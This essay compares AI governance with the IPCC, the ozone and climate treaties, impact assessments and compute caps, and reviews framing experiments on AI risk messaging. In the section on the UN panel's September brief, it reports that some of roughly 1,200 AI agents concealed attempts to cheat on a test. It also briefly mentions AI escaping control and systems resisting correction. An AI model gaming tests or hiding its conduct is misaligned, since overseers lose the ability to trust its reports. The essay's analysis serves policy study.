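Governments take part at the beginning and the end of the IPCC's process. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they first agree on a report's scope, outline and budget. They also nominate experts, and the IPCC's bureau picks most of the authors from these nominees. Experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Review editors check that the authors have taken account of every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

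Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The authors are there to make sure every change fits the science, according to the IPCC (2024). The delegates endorse the underlying chapters more loosely, without negotiating each line.

The line-by-line session gives governments a stake in the result, because a minister who later disputes the summary is disputing text that their own government approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, said in 2009 that governments had "full ownership of its contents" because they had all approved the report. *Governmental Approval*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on the procedure, quotes this remark and describes a general expectation that nobody will question an approved summary.

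The drawback is that a single government can block a sentence. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* recounts that Finland wanted the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out. A government can also give up its ownership whenever it wants, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC.

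In late October, just before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, Das (2023) reported in *Google UK's Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted an independent body for AI similar to the IPCC. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had recently proposed the same thing. It was a modest request from people in the industry, since an assessment panel can't stop anyone from building AI, but Hassabis meant it as a starting point. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* notes that he also wanted an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

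The governments at Bletchley asked for a scientific report, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. For the second edition, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. People who disagree sharply about the danger worked on the report, with Kasirzadeh and Kapoor among the writers and Narayanan and Russell among the senior advisers.

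The UN's version began with the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

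| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | Experts chosen by the IPCC's bureau, mostly from nominations | Independent writing team under a chair | The 40 members |
| Governments' role in the text | Agree the outline, review drafts, approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | None; they hear updates up to twice a year |
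| Main reports | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year, plus shorter briefs |
| Scope | Climate change | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |

By December 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a preliminary report and at least one brief. The members first met in March and finished the report in three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report represents what the panel (2026) calls a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. It came out on 1 July, in time for the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities, and the next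 annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

The brief followed in September and examined the Hugging Face break-in. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some concealed their attempts to cheat on a test. The panel plans further briefs, including one on whether existing AI rules work.

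AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) describes the panel as aiming to be to AI what the IPCC is to climate. The resolution that set up the panel never mentions the IPCC, but it calls for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, wording so close to the IPCC's that coincidence is unlikely. The analogy shaped the panel's procedures much less than its mandate. The IPCC has three permanent working groups, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested writing four into the resolution, including one on capabilities and risks. Governments instead let the panel set up groups "as needed" and gave themselves no power to approve its text.

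Leaving out government approval makes sense because AI is advancing quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008) gives five to seven years as the usual gap between the IPCC's main assessments. Even at the slower rate, task length would grow nearly 400-fold in five years. A yearly report also becomes outdated quickly, since the same trend implies a three- to eightfold increase before the next one.

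But a government that never agreed to a finding can ignore it without consequence. The agreement between the two AI reports is also weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected groups, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for some of its main claims. The United Nations University (2025) concludes that scientific consensus bodies may help countries only if they are "well structured and fit for purpose". For AI, this might mean combining the two approaches, with a panel that publishes at its own speed and governments that formally respond to a few of its findings each year.

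The UN panel looks beyond climate for safety practices. In Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, panel member Qinghua Lu names aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The IPCC has none of these functions, so governments that want them would need something more like a treaty organisation.

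### What the ozone and climate treaties teach about free riding

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the environmental treaty that people most want to copy. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Every member of the UN has since joined, and countries have phased out nearly all production of CFCs and the other main ozone-depleting chemicals.

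Such a treaty has to overcome each country's incentive to quit. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each one that restrains itself gives up 5.5 but provides every country, including itself, with a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 4.5 overall. If all ten act, each receives 10 and gains 4.5 overall. But a country that quits while the other nine continue still receives 9 and gives up nothing, so it gains 9 instead of 4.5.

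Countries keep leaving until six remain, each gaining 0.5. If one of the six quit, the other five would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they would give up too and the quitter would get nothing. The treaty therefore holds at six members, while the four countries outside each get a benefit of 6 without contributing.

The Montreal Protocol avoided this trap in several ways. American officials calculated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more to the United States than replacing CFCs would cost, even if no other country acted. In the example, this is like raising a country's own benefit from 1 to 6, so that it would restrain itself without a treaty. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. With ten members, staying in is worth 4.5 and quitting 9, so a trade penalty above 4.5 would keep everyone in.

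Industry support and help for developing countries also made it easier to join the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support a phase-out and had substitutes on the way. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their switch away from CFCs.

The Kyoto and Paris agreements lacked most of this. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding greenhouse gas targets for rich countries but none for developing countries. The United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, and faced no serious penalty. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. This helped bring in almost every country, but the total emissions cut depends on what each is willing to offer. The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice.

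AI meets some of the Montreal Protocol's conditions better than climate change does. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An agreement between the two could cover 90% of that computing power, whereas no two countries account for 90% of greenhouse gas emissions. A few countries also control essential parts of the supply chain for AI chips. If they refused to sell chips to countries outside a treaty, the restriction could work like the protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members.

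The other conditions are harder to meet. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, and governments could see it in satellite pictures. They have no comparable picture of losing control of AI. AI also has no safe substitute yet, and no unit that inspectors could count as they counted tonnes of CFCs.

The ten-country example also leaves out rivalry between countries. A country that stops developing AI may fall behind a rival that carries on, whereas cutting emissions doesn't make a country's rivals much more powerful. How much a country loses by holding back on AI therefore depends on what others do. But a government that thinks an uncontrollable system would endanger its own citizens first has a selfish reason for caution, as the United States did over skin cancer. How much countries free ride thus depends partly on what their governments believe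 about the risk, which is one reason scientific assessment matters for treaties too.

No treaty limits how powerful AI systems may become, so there is no treaty text that could show Montreal's influence. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For now, people use the ozone comparison to explain what a treaty would need. Proposals to restrict chips resemble Montreal's trade rules, but Hatz traces one of the clearest, "Chips for Peace", to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Under "Chips for Peace", participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out.

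### Impact assessments, with some of the public left out

Environmental law's influence is easiest to document in impact assessments. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, such as dams and highways, before going ahead. An agency has to consider alternatives, publish a draft and answer comments. Courts can send a decision back if the agency skipped a step, but they can't stop a project just because it will do harm.

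In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for software that public agencies use to make decisions, such as who gets welfare payments. The institute named environmental impact assessment as one of its models and kept the most important features of that process. Agencies would disclose the systems they planned to use, invite comments, and let people challenge the assessment.

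Canada adopted a version of this as policy in 2019. Federal departments fill in a questionnaire about each automated decision system, and their answers determine which of four levels it is assigned. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments publish the results but, unlike an American agency planning a dam, they don't have to invite public comment first.

This matters because the environmental act gets much of its force from outsiders. A department assessing its own software has little reason to look for problems, unlike someone who lives near a proposed dam. The EU's AI Act also requires some organisations, mainly public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. This requirement is more closely related to human rights and data protection assessments than to environmental ones, and Hatz notes that the AI Act draws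 on product-safety law. So the environmental model clearly shaped the 2018 proposal, but its influence on the rules that followed is weaker.

A dam stays in one place and its effects are tied to one river, but a general-purpose AI model can acquire new tools and users after it has been assessed. The UN panel therefore wants evaluators to look at the whole deployed system, including its tools, setting and users. The panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some measure only inputs. For an impact assessment, that could mean counting completed forms without checking whether anyone changed a system because of one.

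### Data as pollution

Lawyers can also use the pollution analogy to broaden who counts as a victim. Privacy law usually focuses on whether a company has harmed the person whose data it holds, and whether that person agreed. In *Data Pollution* (2019), the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar argued that this misses harm to everybody else. If a campaign uses millions of people's data to manipulate an election, the result also affects people who never had an account, much as a factory's pollution affects people downwind even if its customers consented.

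Ben-Shahar then asked which tools of environmental law might fit: limits on how much data companies collect, taxes on that data, and liability for leaks modeled on liability for oil spills. The pollution metaphor turns a private dispute into a public one and makes a tax thinkable, which a law based on consent would not do.

Comparing data to pollution has a weakness, because data isn't uniformly harmful as CO2 is. The same hospital records may save lives when used in research and ruin lives if they leak. A tax on the amount of data would treat both cases the same. Governments have mostly kept to privacy laws built around individual rights, so the comparison has so far been used more to argue for new laws than to write them.

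### Acting before the evidence is in

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a fairly mild version of the precautionary principle; stricter versions require banning a technology until its makers have proved it safe.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, but those that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma about controlling a technology early or late, but adds that a premature rule can itself become hard to remove.

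Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, lean towards acting early. They treat AI as a complex system, one in which many parts interact and small failures can cascade. Intervening in such a system can do less good the longer officials wait for better evidence. For example, closing a border against a new disease does the most good in the first weeks, when officials know least, and may be pointless by the time they understand the disease well. The same could be true of AI systems that spread quickly.

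To address the risk of acting wrongly, they draw partly on "adaptive management" from climate and environmental policy, which means revising rules as new information comes in. They find some provision for this in several AI frameworks. The US standards agency NIST, for example, calls its risk framework a "living document". But the frameworks don't specify what information should lead to a change. Policies that are easy to revise can also be easy to revoke, as when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025.

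Kolt and colleagues also object to the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. In a complex system, some of the worst effects may not be reasonably foreseeable. A precautionary law would cover at least some of these, so the definition suggests that precaution had limited influence on this part of the act. But such a law is hard to write, because a company can't easily show that it has guarded against something no one has thought of.

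### Four lessons from energy policy

A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, draws four lessons for AI from American energy and climate policy. It calls AI "climate change on steroids" because both pose global and possibly irreversible risks, but AI's could arrive within years.

The first lesson is that a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong action. The article takes this from the economist Martin Weitzman, who wrote in 2014 about the "fat tails" of climate risk. A distribution has a fat tail when very large losses, though unlikely, are not as unlikely as one would expect from the ordinary ones. For example, suppose that the chance of losing more than *x* units, where *x* is at least 1, is

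1 / *x*^1.1.

The chance of losing more than 1,000 units is then only about 1 in 2,000. But those rare cases account for half of the average loss of 11 units. A government that ignored everything less likely than 1 in 1,000 would ignore more than half of the expected damage.

Nobody knows whether losses from AI follow anything like this curve. If the exponent were 3 instead of 1.1, losses above 1,000 units would contribute almost nothing to the average. Harms from the policies could have fat tails too. The UN panel warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture, and a badly designed licensing system might cause that concentration. Weitzman's reasoning is a good argument against dismissing the danger because it is improbable, but it doesn't show which policy to choose.

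The second lesson is that communities often support oil fields and wind farms when they have a say and get something in return, such as jobs, lease payments or money for schools. One large solar project in Indiana met strong opposition at first but now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and land leases. According to the article, local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of investment in American data centres. The lesson applies easily to data centres because they are large buildings, much like power stations. It is less useful to people worried about what the models do, since a town that turns down a data centre will still live with AI that runs somewhere else.

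Third, governments could save some of the profits. Alaska and Norway put part of their oil revenue into permanent investment funds. The article suggests financing a similar fund with a "token tax" on the units of text that AI systems process, or with changes to capital gains taxes, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund. An AI fund could invest its money as the oil funds do, but the government's claim to that money is different. Norway owned the oil under its seabed and could set terms before anyone drilled. Governments don't own the abilities of AI models, so they would have to tax companies that can lobby against the tax or move some of their business elsewhere.

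The last lesson is to plan for workers who lose their jobs. Research on the decline of coal has produced ideas such as wage insurance, wider health coverage and training for growing industries, and the article adds a universal basic income. Coal miners are concentrated in particular regions, but AI could affect truck drivers, accountants and many others across the country at the same time, which would make regional aid less useful and general insurance more useful.

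The author acknowledges that many of these energy policies are "resting on bookshelves, gathering dust", so they can't count as proven remedies for AI policy to copy. The comparison did shape the author's advice, which draws on years of research on energy workers, but that doesn't show that it shaped any law.

### Why a limit on computing power is not an emissions cap

Some AI rules already depend on how much computing power developers use to train a model. Biden's executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Crossing either threshold triggers duties but is not forbidden. Some people want a cap instead, and in 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower as training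 became more efficient.

This sounds like an emissions cap, which also falls from year to year. But governments lower an emissions cap in order to cut pollution, whereas this ceiling would have to fall just to keep AI where it is. If training became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall after five years to

10^26 / 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23

to rule out models of the same ability. That is only slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At first, officials would need to watch a few giant companies. Five years later they would need to watch everyone who could afford to train a GPT-3, and by then that would be a much longer list.

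A ceiling on the computing power used to train AI has to apply to each model, as a speed limit applies to each car, rather than to the total, as a carbon budget does. Under many emissions caps, a company that can cut pollution cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. This doesn't harm the climate, because only total emissions matter. If ten AI companies each held a permit for 10^25 operations and one bought the other nine permits, the total would also be unchanged, but the buyer could then train a single model with 10^26 operations, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

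In the research Hatz reviewed, writers who want to govern computing power usually start from uranium controls rather than climate policy. Chips appeal to them because chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects. The comparison to an emissions cap is mostly a convenient way to explain the idea to people who know climate policy.

### What a loose comparison can do

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that much of the research borrows ideas instead of whole policies. This defence would also cover many comparisons with climate policy.

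The Cold War has supplied a vocabulary for rivalry over AI. Each superpower held back from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by being able to sabotage the necessary infrastructure. The comparison works if each side can find and damage something the other needs, even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb. Whether each side can do this is open to debate.

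In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this failure that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. People who propose international control of advanced AI today can still cite the plan as a serious precedent.

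The same approach has helped to expose problems with an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most of the analyses in Hatz's review find that the IAEA could not simply be copied, because it has had trouble enforcing its own rules and software is harder to inspect than uranium. But Mauricio Baker argues that inspections might work if they focused on chips and governments began developing the methods early. Others propose combining functions of the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and the body that sets standards for civil aviation.

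A critic can reply that this defence makes an analogy almost impossible to fault, because any likeness supports a policy and any failure of the likeness counts as a lesson. Loose comparisons offered only as inspiration also steer people towards particular policies. Someone who starts from uranium will look for a material to control, and someone who starts from the IPCC will propose a report. Both may overlook options that neither history contains.

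The historical evidence is often a single case, a problem that some of the scholars in Hatz's review acknowledge. The Baruch Plan failed amid Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux's lesson about locking in an advantage is plausible, but someone who blamed the secrecy would advise AI negotiators to be more open, and one case is not enough to tell which lesson is right.

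## What surveys and experiments show about framing, 2011 to 2026

Researchers can test whether a comparison steers people towards particular policies by giving two groups the same facts in different words. If the groups answer differently, the gap is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by the wording rather than by new facts. The best-known test of a metaphor is about crime, and Maas cites it in his review of AI metaphors.

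### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what the city should do. Among those who had read about a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest mainly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

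In further experiments, changing one word in the opening sentence produced almost as large a gap, 71% against 54%. But when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, the two groups gave the same answers. The metaphor also influenced which information people wanted to see next, but only when it came in the first sentence rather than the last. This suggests that readers use an early metaphor to organise what follows. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

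Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four more experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences beforehand. Reading about rising crime moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read. The fourth experiment had 1,026 people, but the first three had only about 250 each, spread over six versions of the text, so those three could easily have missed a small effect.

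The dispute then came to depend on how to classify one of the five policies, which included neighbourhood watch schemes. Both teams had counted it as enforcement, based on ratings from 35 people in 2011. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) asked 242 new people, who rated it closer to reform. Reclassifying the policy reversed the result of the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment that offered only two policies, street patrols and school reform. In it, 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group chose patrols.

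| Experiment | People | Support for enforcement, beast group minus virus group |
|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | +18 points |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | +17 points |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, readers of the original text | 350 | −6 points |
| The same 350 people, with neighbourhood watch counted as reform | 350 | +5 points |
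| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | +8 points |

Reclassifying answers after seeing the results is suspect because it often lets researchers find an effect. Here the researchers had new ratings to justify it, and the experiment with two policies avoids the problem, but that experiment's result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) provided still weaker evidence. It found the expected difference among 115 students, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed the two approaches equally, and only with a test for a difference in the predicted direction.

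On this evidence, a metaphor might shift opinion on crime by a few percentage points, and the effect could be close to zero. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the effect as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In their 2015 experiment with two policies, the metaphor shifted opinion by 8 points, while the gap between the parties was 22 points.

Crime is also a favourable case for metaphor because the beast and the virus each suggest a clear response. Before the first experiment, 28 people said what they would do about a real beast or virus in a city. Everyone asked about the beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it, and everyone asked about the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread. It is much less obvious what people would want to do about an AI system that resembles an oil company. Some might want a tax, some might want to break the company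 up, and others might conclude that nobody can stop it.

Few people seem to make these comparisons themselves. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked roughly 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups, led by tools and brains (10% each) and search engines (9%). None of the groups covered comparisons to corporations, economies or climate change, though about a tenth of the answers fitted no group. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less, but the survey can't show whether the metaphor caused the distrust or the reverse.

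### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Experiments on AI have mostly varied which danger people read about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

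Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about either the existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

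The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

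The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes's conclusion that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments measured worry soon after people had read a few headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper's front page and a parliament's timetable have less room. If talk of extinction does crowd out other problems, it may do so among editors and legislators, whom the experiments didn't study.

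### Which messages make people want to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to test 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

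According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. In the detailed results, however, it ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method can only rank messages against one another. In its simplest form, each message gets the score

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

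Every set of four has one winner and one loser, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero. The scores therefore show how the 18 messages compare with each other, not whether any of them would get people to sign a petition. Wording also affects a theme's score. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of one line about an AI therapist. Existential risk had only three messages, so it is hard to say how much of its result comes from the theme and how much from the wording.

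Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for regulation. They did not test comparisons with the Industrial Revolution or climate change, but if they are right, a comparison with the Industrial Revolution might work better because it leads naturally to the subject of jobs.

A real incident may persuade some people whom warnings do not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, where conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard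 of. Catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to people in both groups.

This evidence is only suggestive because Engagious does not report the number of participants and did not randomly assign them to the two scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. In the first round, people supported the six proposed policies, which included mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those policies might therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could escape human control.

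### Human-like wording and a packet of warnings

Writers who compare AI to large organisations often describe both as if they were people, as Russell does when he says the oil industry outwitted everybody. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like descriptions of AI change what readers think of it. They recruited 900 Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

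Most of these people read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Each text came in two versions. For example, one version called recommendation systems "smart engines" and the other called them "complex sets of algorithms". People answered questions about AI before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues compared how much each group's answers changed.

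They measured the evidence with Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none.

A value well above 1 supports an effect, a value well below 1 supports no effect, and a value near 1 is inconclusive. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no difference between the human-like and the plainer wording, and the other was inconclusive. The wording could still have a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading the news.

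To test whether people's views could change at all in a single session, Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. They chose warnings because earlier work by Palm and colleagues (2025), on articles stressing AI's benefits or risks, suggested that a focus on risk can change how people see AI.

After reading the warnings, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). The result for loss of control was inconclusive, and views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed.

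The warnings include a line that AI's abilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". This is the closest the experiment comes to the comparisons that writers on AI risk use, but nobody can tell whether it had any effect, because the same people also read pages of other arguments and facts. Hou and colleagues also judged the warnings only by comparing readers' answers before and after. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, which might explain part of the drop in confidence. The result for AI's effect on society is firmer because people answered the same single question both times.

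### People who thought other dangers mattered more

The 2023 statement on extinction also makes a comparison, ranking the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The group then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 31% disagreed with the statement. According to the group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed, or about 11% of the whole sample, said that other priorities mattered more.

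Many of them named climate change, although the statement doesn't mention it. One person wrote that environmental change "will make us extinct way way sooner". Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43% versus 28%). Another 23% of those who disagreed didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet.

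Rethink Priorities warns that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but adds that people may reject the ranking without becoming less worried about AI. The survey can't show whether the comparison has these effects, because everyone read the same statement. To find out, researchers would have to give some people a version that doesn't mention pandemics or nuclear war.

The same uncertainty applies to the climate analogy. Someone who worries a great deal about climate change might take AI more seriously after hearing the two compared, but might also take the comparison as a claim that AI deserves equal attention, and object to that.

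### An experiment that would test the comparisons

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to testing analogies, because some of its texts use metaphors for AI. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. It published the results in May 2026.

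All the texts were about bias. One, which said that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people, raised agreement by 6.5% that biased generative AI causes harm, compared with a group that read nothing. A version of the echo metaphor that didn't mention power raised it by only 1.75%. One of the other texts described an economic system rigged in favour of corporations, and another described AI as mining data. Neither of these likened AI itself to a corporation or an industry, and the text about corporations presented them as the owners of AI.

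None of these studies isolates the effect of comparing AI with climate change, a corporation or an industrial economy. An experiment could do so by giving five groups the same short passage explaining how people might lose control of AI. One group would read the passage with neutral text about as long as the comparisons. The other four would each read it with one comparison, to climate change, an oil company, the Industrial Revolution or nuclear weapons. Each comparison should be worded in several ways, so that the result doesn't depend on one clumsy sentence.

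Some participants should also read about climate change or oil companies without any comparison to AI. In the experiments by Steen and colleagues, reading about crime changed people's preferences whatever the metaphor. Reading about a warming planet might likewise make people gloomier about everything, including AI.

The researchers would first need to ask a separate sample which policies seem to fit each comparison, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did for crime. People might connect climate change with treaties and oil companies with taxes or lawsuits, but the trouble over neighbourhood watches shows that researchers shouldn't guess. The main experiment could then measure support for those policies, worry about losing control, and whether people believe anything can be done.

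It should also test whether people who have read about an oil company can explain how a system with a badly chosen objective might come to resist correction. The climate comparison could teach people that small harms add up but also leave them thinking the danger is decades away, so the researchers should ask when they expect it to arrive.

The sample would have to be large. For a result near 50%, the usual rule of thumb is

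people per group ≈ 4 / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference the researchers want to have an 80% chance of detecting. A difference of 5 percentage points requires about 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 for the five main groups. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had about 260 per group in their 2015 experiment with two policies.

Averages could hide opposite reactions, especially in the United States, where opinion on climate change follows party lines. If the climate comparison raised support for a treaty by 5 points among Democrats and lowered it by 5 among Republicans, the average effect would be zero in an evenly split sample. Groups of 1,600, half from each party, would be just large enough to detect this difference. The researchers should specify a small number of such tests in advance. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if the comparisons had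 no effect.

They should also question the same people again a month later, since every experiment described here measured opinions within a single session. Paying 8,000 people $2 for each of the two rounds would cost only $32,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

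## Climate change and AI as rival dangers in public debate, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners have had to choose their comparisons without an experiment like that one. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On its *Statement on AI Risk* page, the centre said that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that it hoped a short text would help.

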